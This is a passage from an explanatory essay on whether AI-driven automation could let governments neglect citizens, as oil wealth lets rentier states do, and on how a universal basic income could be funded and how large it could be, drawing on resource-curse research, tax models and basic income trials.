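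This is a good objection if automation is slow and affects most workers at about the same time. It is weaker if AI replaces one occupation after another, because people who have already lost their jobs can't strike and those still working may not feel threatened yet.

### What oil states show

Rentier states live mainly on income from a resource such as oil, instead of taxing their citizens' work. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. A separate analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil was bad for democracy. Researchers have not found a consistent effect like this for other minerals.

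The timing suggests that it matters who gets the money. From 1960 to 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross attributes the change to the 1970s, when many governments seized their oil industries from foreign companies and began collecting the profits themselves. By this reasoning, AI profits would be more dangerous if they went to an unaccountable government than if they were spread among many owners.

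A common explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and buy off opponents. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia's Blora district supports part of this. Ross reports that a "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment did not. But the experiment tested how citizens behave, and the intelligence curse is mainly about what governments want. If people watch money more closely when they consider it theirs, a dividend they all regarded as personal property might keep them politically active.

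#### Does oil cause autocracy?

Oil and autocracy could go together without oil causing autocracy. A dictator may frighten away every business except oil companies, leaving the country dependent on oil. Some oil-rich regions may also have been autocratic for reasons that predate their oil industries.

Haber and Menaldo dealt with this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no sign that countries became less democratic as their oil income rose. Ross, a party to this dispute, replies that the result disappears once the analysis allows for a different effect after 1980. He also points out that oil companies explore less in badly governed countries, which should make oil look less harmful than it is.

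The two sides may disagree because Haber and Menaldo looked at changes in oil income, while most studies that find a curse look at the level of that income. A ruler may need many years of high oil income to build a lasting system of patronage, in which case a single good year would change little. Oil can also make a country richer, which may help democracy and offset some of the damage.

Later work has not settled whether there is a political resource curse. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found apparent evidence of a curse when they did not account for earlier institutions that favoured democracy. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson say there is still no consensus that the curse exists, but there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises autocracies.

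The evidence about democracies, which matters more for the United States and its allies, is mixed. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no benefit, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms weaker ones. Local studies give more reason for concern. In Brazil, a 10% rise in windfall payments to town governments was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in corruption found by random audits, and with less educated mayoral candidates. A democracy funded by AI revenue might therefore keep holding elections but still become worse governed.

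### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway is the best example for optimists. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a capable civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) found a similar pattern in 12 countries, comparing each with a weighted average of similar countries without an oil shock. Most became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

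Strong limits on the executive seem to be part of the reason. Masi and colleagues (2024) found that income from resources such as oil weakened governments' ability to raise taxes, except where institutions constrained the executive. Guyana is an encouraging recent case. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that its politics have not fundamentally changed despite a very large oil discovery. But Guyana began producing oil only in 2019, so any long-run effect may not have appeared yet.

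No rich, established democracy has become an autocracy because it found oil. This gives some reason for optimism, but there are too few such countries to rule out a serious danger. If five countries each had a 30% chance of losing their democracy, there would still be about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five kept it.

None of them depends almost entirely on oil revenue, either. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians still staff the hospitals, police and army, and pay most of the other taxes. Norway shows that a good democracy can manage a large windfall, but its government has always needed its people's work and taxes.

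The Gulf monarchies show that people can live comfortably without political power. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog ask why some oil-rich rulers are generous and others aren't. They compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

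Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt. Oman's rulers, for example, faced a serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would have this effect after AGI, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Even a ruler who had used welfare to keep the peace could later return to repression. A ruler might still want public support against rivals within the elite, but unarmed citizens would be less useful allies.

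The Gulf also complicates the idea that power comes from being needed. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, but they can't vote and their host governments can deport them. Citizens get most of the benefits, although the economy needs their labour much less. Belonging to the favoured group can evidently matter more than being useful. But citizens don't control their governments either, and their rulers still rely on some of them as officials and soldiers.

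### Would a basic income make people safer?

A basic income makes workers today more independent because they can more easily afford to quit a bad job or join a strike. But if there were no jobs, everyone would depend on whoever made the payments. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to solve the economic problem would give it economic power over its citizens just as they lost their economic power over the state.

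Citizens' political power would depend heavily on how easily officials could stop their payments. If everyone automatically receives the same amount, an official can't punish a critical journalist by withholding money. A government could still do so if it could freeze individual accounts or pay only people with a valid digital identity.

The government could also cut the payment without announcing a cut. If prices rose 5% a year and the payment stayed the same, it would lose 39% of its value in ten years. Even a payment that kept up with prices could leave people with a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose payments start at 30% of national output, and output doubles every two years while the population stays the same. After ten years the economy would be 32 times as large, and the payments would be less than 1% of it. People would be no poorer, but they would have much less economic influence.

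The same growth would let a government give everyone today's average income for about 3% of output, so even slightly altruistic rulers might be willing to pay. Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition have no natural limit. A government in an arms race could decide that it needed the 3% for weapons. People might well live comfortably on these payments, but they would have no way to make the government provide them.

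#### Are shares safer than payments?

Citizens' shares in AI companies would grow in value with the economy, and a government would usually have to change property law to take them. Other shareholders, including rich and foreign ones, would have reason to resist that change. But many oil companies lost their property in the 1970s despite having good lawyers and powerful home governments. A government could also avoid open confiscation by taxing dividends heavily or letting the companies issue new shares to insiders.

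| Form of income | How people could lose it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment set in the yearly budget | A vote, a new condition or inflation | Elections |
| Dividend from a public fund | The government spends or redirects the fund | Elections and the fund's own rules |
| Personal shares that people can sell | Poor or badly informed owners sell cheaply | Property law and the interests of other shareholders |
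| Personal shares that nobody can sell | A change in the law or the share register | Property law and the number of people who would notice |

Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, and many soon sold them for very little. Banning citizens from selling their shares would prevent this, but the shares would then be worth only the dividends the law guaranteed, which would make them more like a state benefit.

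People can also own shares in a company without controlling it. Someone with a hundred-millionth of an AI company has almost no say in it, and managers could ignore millions of such owners unless they voted together. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shares would protect people best if they carried votes that could remove the management.

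A technical system might also substitute for the strike. Automated factories could be built to stop unless citizens regularly renewed their permission to run, with every adult holding an equal share of that permission. If enough people withdrew theirs, production would halt. But someone would have to build and guard the controls, and a government with AI loyal to it could replace those controls before people had time to act.

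#### Would a constitutional right hold?

A constitutional right to an income would make cuts to that income harder to pass and easier to recognise, and would give opponents of the cuts a common cause. But other people would have to enforce the right. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 banned racial discrimination in voting in the United States. After federal troops withdrew from the South in 1877, southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to stop most Black citizens from voting, and Congress did not effectively end this until 1965.

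Black workers were essential to the southern economy throughout that period, so economic usefulness did not protect their rights either. They regained the vote through protest, court cases and pressure from the rest of the country. If AI replaced the officials and police who carry out court orders, a constitutional right would depend on whether those systems obeyed the courts when the government told them not to. AI trained to uphold the law could then provide some of the protection that citizens now get from their economic leverage.

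People would have more power to demand any such protection while governments still needed them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues for passing such taxes before governments lose their reason to help. An early law could still be repealed, but many people would defend a fund that had been paying out for years.

### What could settle the question sooner?

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of state revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If taxes on AI companies came to provide as large a share as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia, the conditions for the intelligence curse would be in place. Researchers would also need to check whether schools, benefits and civil liberties declined more in countries that relied on AI taxes than in similar ones, because revenue figures alone wouldn't show whether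 citizens had lost any power.

A fall in the share of national income that goes to workers is not a fully reliable warning, because wages could rise at the same time. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that this share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrial economies it examines. The paper also describes a danger to democracy if workers own little of the capital, so capital ownership is worth tracking too.

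Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major company decisions AI makes, how complicated laws become and how well democratic processes still influence policy. The last measure is the most useful for testing whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. AI will probably replace some occupations years before others, so researchers could follow the people who lose their jobs first. If these people keep voting and governments keep paying for their benefits and their children's schools, that would support the optimists. If governments cut this spending even though most voters wanted to keep it, that would be direct evidence for the pessimists.

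Good early results would be less informative than bad ones. Both sides expect governments to keep serving people whose work they need, and displaced workers would have relatives and neighbours who still had jobs and could vote and strike on their behalf. The oil studies also suggest that damage may appear only after many years of high revenue. A country could therefore pass every test in the first decade of automation and still fail later, when it no longer needed anyone's work.

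## How would a universal income be paid for, and how large could it be?

Whether a government would keep paying people it no longer needed is a political question, but the most it could pay each person is the share of output it collects for the payment, multiplied by output per person. The United States produces roughly $88,000 per person a year, so 10% of output would give each person about $8,800 a year. If output per person grew tenfold, the same 10% would give each person about $88,000.

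A government can therefore raise the payment by taking a larger share of output or by waiting for growth. Even if it took all output, it couldn't pay $1 million a person in today's money, the kind of sum the Citizen's Dividend reaches in *AI 2040*, until output per person had grown more than elevenfold. Growth can raise the payment far more than a larger share can, but how long that takes depends on the growth rate. Output per person takes 78 years to grow tenfold at 3% a year, and less than nine years at 30%.

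Some things would stay scarce. Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) predicts that good homes in good locations will become extremely valuable. Someone with an $88,000 dividend could buy far more of what robots make, but might still be outbid for a Manhattan flat by someone who owned shares in the robots.

### Gross and net cost

Many proposals start from $1,000 a month. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimates that paying this to every American adult would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or 11% of output. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor that paying every American would cost $3.7 trillion, half of today's federal budget. That amount would cover only about 308 million people. Paying all 340 million or so would cost nearly $4.1 trillion.

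These are gross costs. The net cost, or the money that moves from some people to others, is smaller because most people would also pay some of the tax that funded the payment. Suppose a country has three people and funds a $12,000 payment with a 15% tax on income.

| Income | Tax | Payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 | +$9,000 |
| $60,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 | +$3,000 |
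| $160,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | −$12,000 |

Paying three people $12,000 each has a gross cost of $36,000, but the net cost, the amount that moves from the richest person to the other two, is only $12,000. Suppose machines then take over the work, and the richest person owns them all and receives $240,000 while the others earn nothing. With the same tax and payment, the gross cost stays the same but the net cost doubles to $24,000, because the other two no longer pay any of the tax.

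The gross cost still matters because it sets the tax rate, which affects how much people work and invest. A government could lower the cost by paying only the poor, but a payment that shrinks as income rises discourages work much as a tax does.

### Why taxes on wages would fail

Mills (2025) says in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* that 84% of federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes. Some of that is tax on dividends and other investment income, but most of it depends on wages.

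The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though the company had no input into the analysis, according to Korinek and Lockwood.) A higher rate takes more from each hour of work, but people then work fewer hours, so at some rate revenue peaks. As a share of output, the peak is

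(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, so 1 − α is the workers' share. How strongly people change their working hours when their take-home pay changes is measured by ε, and the table uses an illustrative value of 0.5.

| Workers' share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Most it can raise, as a share of output |
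|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

All US taxes together raise about 25% of output today. If workers' share of output fell to 30%, an 87% tax on wages would raise about the same amount, leaving almost nothing for a basic income.

Wage-tax revenue could still grow in dollars. If output grew tenfold while workers' share fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would rise by two-thirds. The resulting revenue might be enough to maintain today's government services, but it could not fund a universal income that kept pace with the economy.

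Governments have adopted new taxes in response to economic change before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, cites the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and the value added tax in the century's later decades, and says such responses sometimes came late.

### What each source would have to provide

The next table shows what it would take to pay $8,800 a person at today's level of output. It assumes that consumption is two-thirds of output, capital income one-third, and income from land and other natural resources one-twentieth. It ignores how people would respond, which would raise the required rates.

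| Source | What it would take | Easiest way to avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | 15% on top of all prices | Buy abroad or off the books | Small if the rate stays constant |
| Tax on capital income | An extra 30% of profits, interest and rent | Invest abroad or save less | Large |
| Tax on land and resources | Impossible, since taking all of this income would pay only $4,400 | Very hard to avoid | Almost none |
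| Tax on AI use | 50% on AI sales worth a fifth of output | Run a downloaded model privately | Large if businesses pay it |
| Publicly owned shares | A fund of about $75 trillion that pays out 4% a year | Issue new shares to insiders or move the company | Small if the state buys them, large if it seizes them |

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes for the period when AI has replaced most labour but people still account for most consumption. They estimate that a 37.5% tax on all consumption would raise as much as American governments now collect in total. Funding a universal income of $8,800 a person as well would take the rate to about 52%.

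A constant consumption tax does little to discourage saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 5% by waiting a year. With a 37.5% tax, the $100 buys $72.70 worth of goods now or $76.40 worth next year, so waiting still brings 5% more. A 50% tax on investment income would cut the reward for waiting to 2.5%.

Recipients would pay the tax too. At a 37.5% rate, an $8,800 payment would buy goods priced at $6,400 before tax. Poor people would still gain overall, because everyone gets the same payment but rich people spend more and so pay more tax.

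Many countries already have a value added tax that they could raise. Higher rates would tempt people to hide sales or do more for themselves at home, and Korinek and Lockwood expect these responses to become the main limits on taxation once it no longer matters much whether taxes discourage work. The bigger danger is that the owners of AI might consume very little. If they reinvested so much that consumption fell from two-thirds of output to one-fifth, a 37.5% tax on consumption would raise only 7.5% of output.

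### Taxing capital

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, concludes that if robots can replace workers, a global tax on capital, with higher rates for richer people, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They argue that machines today need workers to use them. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so when rich people buy more machines, each extra machine earns less and workers become more valuable. That has limited how far inequality could grow through saving alone. If robots can use the hammers, this limit disappears and nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the robots. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

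In today's economy, a tax on capital makes a country poorer than it would have been but has little effect on its long-run growth rate. If machines build machines, the tax slows growth permanently because it reduces saving. In a hypothetical example, one government takes 5% of output for its citizens and the economy grows 20% a year, while another takes 10% and its economy grows 17% a year. The second government pays its citizens more for the first 27 years, but less from then on.

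Owners could also move their capital abroad, since a factory that needs no workers can be built almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries. When one raises its taxes, the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100% a year, this takes no more than a year. The country that attracted the most capital might then outgrow any country that tried to punish it for its lower taxes, as in Davidson's essay.

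Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances especially heavily. People seem to care less about the money their heirs will have than about money they will spend themselves, so a tax on bequests should reduce saving by less than a tax on money people plan to spend.

#### Would workers end up paying?

The main objection to a capital tax in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) is that it would lower wages. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes 20% of their returns, they will invest only where they can earn 5% before tax. They then fund fewer machines, each worker has less to work with, and wages fall. In this simple model, workers lose more in wages than the tax raises, so they would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving to another country, but savers could still avoid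 it by spending their money instead of investing it.

Albrecht also doubts that workers' share of income will fall to zero. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year as better hardware replaces it. If savers also want a 3% return for delaying their spending, capital can grow without limit only if new machines always earn more than 33% a year. If returns ever drop below that, capital stops growing and workers keep some share, perhaps 20% or 30%.

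The objection that a capital tax lowers wages is strong while most people earn wages. It weakens as wages approach zero, because owners can pass less of the tax on to workers. After that, the main drawback of taxing capital is slower growth. A government could reasonably rely on consumption taxes during the transition and shift to taxing capital later, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

Another reason Trammell and Patel prefer capital taxes is that a flat consumption tax could give everyone a good income and still let a few people end up owning every machine. Someone who worries about concentrated power probably can't accept that outcome, though someone who worries mainly about poverty can.

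#### Profits nobody needed to be promised

Some capital taxes do much less harm. Suppose a company would have built a data centre for an 8% return, but it earns 30%. Economists call the extra 22 points a rent, and the government could tax most of it without stopping the project. A monopoly in AI might earn very large rents. Rents are hard to recognise, though, because a 30% return may be only fair compensation for the risk that the data centre would earn nothing.

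#### Harvesting from machines that don't spend

In the last stage Korinek and Lockwood describe, AI systems own the capital and reinvest what they produce, so neither wages nor consumption provides a tax base. They compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now means a smaller tree later. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax takes about 4% of the AI systems' resources each year, which equals the rate at which people discount the future.

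That result depends on how willing people are to wait. Untaxed, the machines could grow 20% a year, and a 4% tax would leave them growing at 15%. If people care more about a steady income, the best tax rate rises to about 11% and growth falls to 7%. People would then get over two and a half times as much in the first year, but less in the long run. This assumes that a human government can still collect tax from the machines.

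### Taxing land and AI use

Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a land tax could raise only limited revenue. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%, and owners would abandon their land if the tax exceeded what it earned. That share could rise a great deal once robot factories and solar panels covered much of the Earth, but Trammell and Patel think that may be a long way off. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other things with a fixed supply, such as radio spectrum and satellite orbits.

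Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. A token tax would add to that charge. Korinek and Lockwood support one for consumers, since it works like any other sales tax, but they would exempt businesses. Otherwise a law firm would pay the tax when AI drafted a contract, a builder would pay it again through the firm's fees, and the price of a house would include the tax several times.

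A tax on compute falls on the hardware, so it discourages companies from building it, and some people favour the tax for that reason. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, quotes the economist Simon Johnson calling a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. Michel rejects the whole argument, including the claim that American tax law favours capital over labour. A tax that slows automation might protect some jobs for a while, but it would also shrink the output available to share.

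Taxes on AI use would be fairly easy to collect from a few large companies, but a firm could avoid them fairly easily by running a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines or buying AI from a country without the tax. The tax base, AI sales, is also still small. To raise $3.1 trillion, a 10% tax would need $31 trillion of AI sales, more than the entire American economy produces.

### Public shares and wealth funds

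A government that owned part of AI companies would receive dividends without taxing anyone. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI Companies* (2026) reported in June that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were interested in such stakes.

Sam Altman has proposed that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) each give the government a 5% stake. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value the stakes at about $800 billion. They estimate that the government would receive about $1.4 trillion over ten years if it sold a tenth of the shares each year and prices rose 10% a year. That is roughly $400 a year for each American, and the payments would end after the tenth year.

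They prefer a permanent fund, like Norway's, which spends its returns and keeps its capital. Sanders's plan is much larger than Altman's. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the newsletter writer Cameron (2026) describes it as a 50% stake in the major AI companies, worth $7 trillion. If a fund of that size spent 4% of its value a year, it could pay each American about $820 annually.

A fund that paid every American $1,000 a month at the same rate would need about $102 trillion. Mills estimates that all American companies were worth $60 trillion in 2025. Publicly owned shares can't pay for a basic income now, but their value would rise if AI succeeded. If the shares in Sanders's fund became ten times as valuable, it could pay $8,200 a person. Korinek and Lockwood regard public ownership as insurance because it pays little if AI disappoints and people still have wages, but a lot if AI replaces workers.

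How the government gets the shares strongly affects investment. Investors have little to fear if it buys them at the market price or companies give them up willingly, but if it takes half of every successful AI company, investors in the next industry will expect the same treatment. A government that relied on AI dividends would also lose money whenever it delayed a dangerous model, so it might regulate less strictly. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects the prospect of looser regulation helps explain the companies' interest, and that they may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

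A government could also build up a fund by charging companies for what it provides. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes a British fund that would receive payments for scarce grid connections, public data and public investment in AI. Companies would be paying for something they wanted, so this should discourage investment less than forcing them to hand over a stake, but the fund would grow more slowly and take years to become large.

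#### Universal basic compute

In 2024 Altman suggested giving people computing power instead of money. Under this "universal basic compute", everyone would own a share of an advanced AI system's capacity, which they could use, sell or give away.

If people were given a share of compute, most would have to sell some of it to buy food, so its value to them would depend on the market price. If renting out compute brought in 5% of national output and the public received a tenth of that, each American's share would be worth about $440 a year. The idea is more appealing if compute becomes the scarcest thing in the economy, because people's income would then rise with its price. But chips get cheaper, so a share that covered the rent one year might not cover it the next. Whoever ran the data centres could also cut off people's access to their compute.

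### Could AI profits cover the whole cost?

Nayebi tries to work out how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a basic income. He assumes the worst case for workers, in which AI takes over a fixed share of tasks and no new jobs appear. His threshold is

γ* = [ b / (Θ(1 − c) · a^(1/σ) · (Ak)^(1 − 1/σ)) ]^σ

The threshold γ* is the required productivity of AI as a multiple of earlier automation. The other letters, with his values for the United States, are:

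- b, the cost of the basic income as a share of output: 0.11
- Θ, the share of AI profits the public receives: 0.145, the effective federal rate of corporate tax
- c, the share of profits lost to running costs: 0.6
- a, the share of tasks machines can do: 0.42
- σ, how easily the economy can replace the output of one task with that of another: 0.66
- A, general productivity: about 1.07
- k, the capital stock as a multiple of yearly output: about 3.3

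The public receives 0.145 × 0.4 = 0.058 of capital income. The terms in a, A and k multiply to about 0.141, so the denominator is 0.058 × 0.141 = 0.0082. Dividing 0.11 by that gives about 13.5, and raising the result to the power 0.66 gives 5.6. Nayebi concludes that AI needs to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. He expects this by about 2028 if AI's capability doubles every year, and by 2052 if it doubles every ten years.

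The calculation requires capital income to equal 190% of output, which is impossible, because the public receives 5.8% of capital income and needs 11% of output. Even if all output went to owners of capital, the public would receive only 5.8% of it, or about $5,100 a person. No improvement in AI could close the gap between 5.8% and 11%, because it comes from the tax rate.

With the same running costs, the public would have to receive at least 27.5% of AI profits to fund the payment. Nayebi also considers a public share of one-third, which lowers his threshold to about three. That version requires capital income of 83% of output, which is high but possible. It also requires more than doubling the tax on profits, which conflicts with his claim that AI could fund a basic income without additional taxes. The government already spends the revenue from the existing corporate tax, so that money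 is not free to fund the payment.

#### Why competition raises the threshold

When several companies sell similar AI, each has to cut its prices to keep its customers, and profits shrink. Nayebi adds this to his model by assuming that pure profit falls in proportion to the number of equal-sized firms. His formula then gives a threshold of about 3.4 for a monopoly, 5.1 for four firms and 5.4 for ten, compared with 5.6 under perfect competition. These figures are calculated from the impossible 190%, so only their direction is informative.

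Competition leaves less profit to tax for a universal income, but it passes the gains to consumers through lower prices. If ten companies sell cheap AI doctors, people may need a smaller income to live equally well. The larger profits of a monopoly are therefore a poor argument for having one. A monopoly would also give one company much more power, and its profits could fund a universal income only if the government were willing and able to tax them.

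### Plans with automatic triggers

Nobody knows when, or whether, people will need a basic income, so under several proposals governments would pass the law now and start payments later. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress. A token tax and government stakes in leading AI companies would fund direct payments, which would begin automatically when economic indicators crossed set levels. He told Semafor that it would be harder to claim the money after a few companies had replaced many workers.

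Mills has worked out a trigger in detail. His job disruption index adds together:

- the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 without a job
- the gap between two official unemployment rates, which mainly captures people who want more hours
- twice the amount by which prices are rising faster than wages, reduced in line with the share of people employed

The index is normally about 22. Mills estimates that it peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis. If it stayed above 37 for six months, companies would start paying a quarterly tax of a small part of their shares, or the equivalent in cash. The rate would rise with the index, up to just under 2% a year, and the tax would end after the index fell back to about 33.

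That threshold is high. Suppose 30% of people in the age group had no job, compared with 20% normally. Suppose also that the gap between the unemployment rates was five points and prices were rising one point faster than wages. The index would be 30 + 5 + 1.4 = 36.4, and nobody would get anything. The high threshold makes the law easier to pass and prevents an ordinary recession from triggering payments, but it also leaves people waiting for money during a severe crisis.

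In Mills's main scenario, 70% of working-age adults have no job by 2050 and each adult receives $13,630 a year. The scenario assumes that American companies' total value grows 7% a year for 25 years. At 4% growth, with everything else unchanged, the payment would be about $6,700. If the 7% includes 2% inflation, $13,630 in 2050 would buy what about $8,300 buys today.

TaxProf Blog (2026) describes a plan in which an independent body would measure how much unemployment AI was causing and set a national sales tax on AI use accordingly. The rate could be negative, so that the government subsidised AI as long as it wasn't putting people out of work. This should appeal both to people who expect mass unemployment and to those who don't, but the body would have to separate job losses caused by AI from all the others, and companies paying the tax would dispute its estimates.

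### Will people need it?

Bourne thinks it is too early for any of these plans. He told Semafor that American unemployment was still 4.3%, and that early evidence from Anthropic showed no rise in unemployment in the jobs most exposed to AI, though companies were hiring fewer young people for them. He expects people to move into other work through comparative advantage. If AI is a hundred times as good as people at law but only five times as good at childcare, and there isn't enough AI for both, it makes sense to use AI for law and people for childcare.

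Comparative advantage means people will still have useful work to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. If a robot could provide an hour of equally good childcare for $2, few parents would pay a person $20. Bourne's argument is strongest if AI stays scarce or people keep preferring human carers. Although the current unemployment rate is good evidence about how AI affects jobs in 2026, it is weak evidence about how AGI would affect them.

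Total wages could also keep rising while workers' share of income fell. Even if the gains were very uneven, only a few million people would need help, and policies much cheaper than a universal income could provide it.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If it covered half the loss, a worker who went from $70,000 to $50,000 would receive $10,000 a year. Helping five million such workers would cost $50 billion a year, less than 2% of the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month. Wage insurance also rewards people for taking a new job, but it doesn't help those who can't find one.

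Public services can meet differing needs better than equal cash payments can. A $12,000 payment is generous for a healthy person but covers little of the bill for someone who needs a $100,000 operation, while free health care helps both. AI might also make such services much cheaper to run. But officials would decide what to provide, and people would have less freedom to choose. Most countries would probably want a mixture of services and payments, and both would have to come out of the same budget.

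Under a job guarantee, the government employs anyone who wants work. If ten million people took jobs that cost $40,000 each, including wages and materials, the total would be $400 billion, or 13% of the cost of the adult basic income. The guarantee makes sense while there is useful work that nobody is paying for. If machines could do all of it better, the jobs would exist only to give people something to do. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs, who find that governments should then require work in return for money only if it brings benefits that people overlook when deciding for themselves. Examples are structure, friendships and political stability. Otherwise people would be better off taking the money and choosing how to spend their time.

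## What happened where basic incomes were tried or introduced?

No country has paid all its people enough to live on without working. But charities and governments have tested regular payments on smaller groups, and Alaska, Iran and the Marshall Islands have paid modest sums to almost everyone. The trials are better evidence of how people respond to the money, because researchers could compare recipients with similar people who got little or nothing. For how governments sign people up and deliver the money, and how politicians later change the payment, the lasting schemes are better evidence.

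| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 adults on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 people who got $50 a month |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | About 173,000 people on ordinary unemployment benefit |
| Germany | 122 people living alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | About 1,600 people who got no payment |
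| Kenya, long-term payments | About 5,000 people in 44 villages | $22.50 a month | 12 years, until about 2030 | 100 villages that got no payment |

### Do people stop working?

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, organised the trial in Texas and Illinois. The recipients were aged 21 to 40, and the money raised their household income by about 40%. The larger payment went to participants chosen at random.

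Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Other adults in the household cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its income from other sources fell by about 29 cents. Recipients were given $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so a typical household's other income fell by about $3,300, leaving it about $8,100 better off.

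Vivalt and colleagues found little sign that recipients used the money to find better jobs, study or care for their families, as supporters of basic income often hope. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the results rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or looking for work. They took more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. Their jobs didn't get better, although some younger recipients may have stayed in education longer. Recipients spent nearly all the money, mostly on everyday goods and services.

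Recipients reported higher well-being, less stress and better mental health in the first year, but by the second year they were back at the level of the comparison group. In a companion paper on health, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that recipients used more medical care but were no healthier, as measured by surveys and blood tests.

The drop in work was moderate, about 5–6% of hours and income, but it grew over the three years. Participants also knew when the payments would stop, and people who expected them for life might well make bigger changes.

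Smaller American trials look more encouraging. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review by Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid out $481 million. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more. With 100 recipients and 100 others, the difference in employment has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a trial of that size could easily miss a fall of four points.

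*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, is more positive still. It covers more than 40 pilots and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes it counted. Some of that evidence comes from participants' own accounts, with no comparison group. In Texas and Illinois, incomes rose among both recipients and the comparison group over the three years, so a rise among recipients doesn't by itself show that the money caused it.

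Researchers have also struggled to find lasting benefits beyond the extra income itself. *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (Landry, 2024), a review of American pilots, discusses possible reasons. One of the longest trials, Baby's First Years, gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month and 600 others $20. In 2025 its researchers reported that four years of the larger payment had not measurably improved the children's language, behaviour or brain activity.

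#### Finland and Germany

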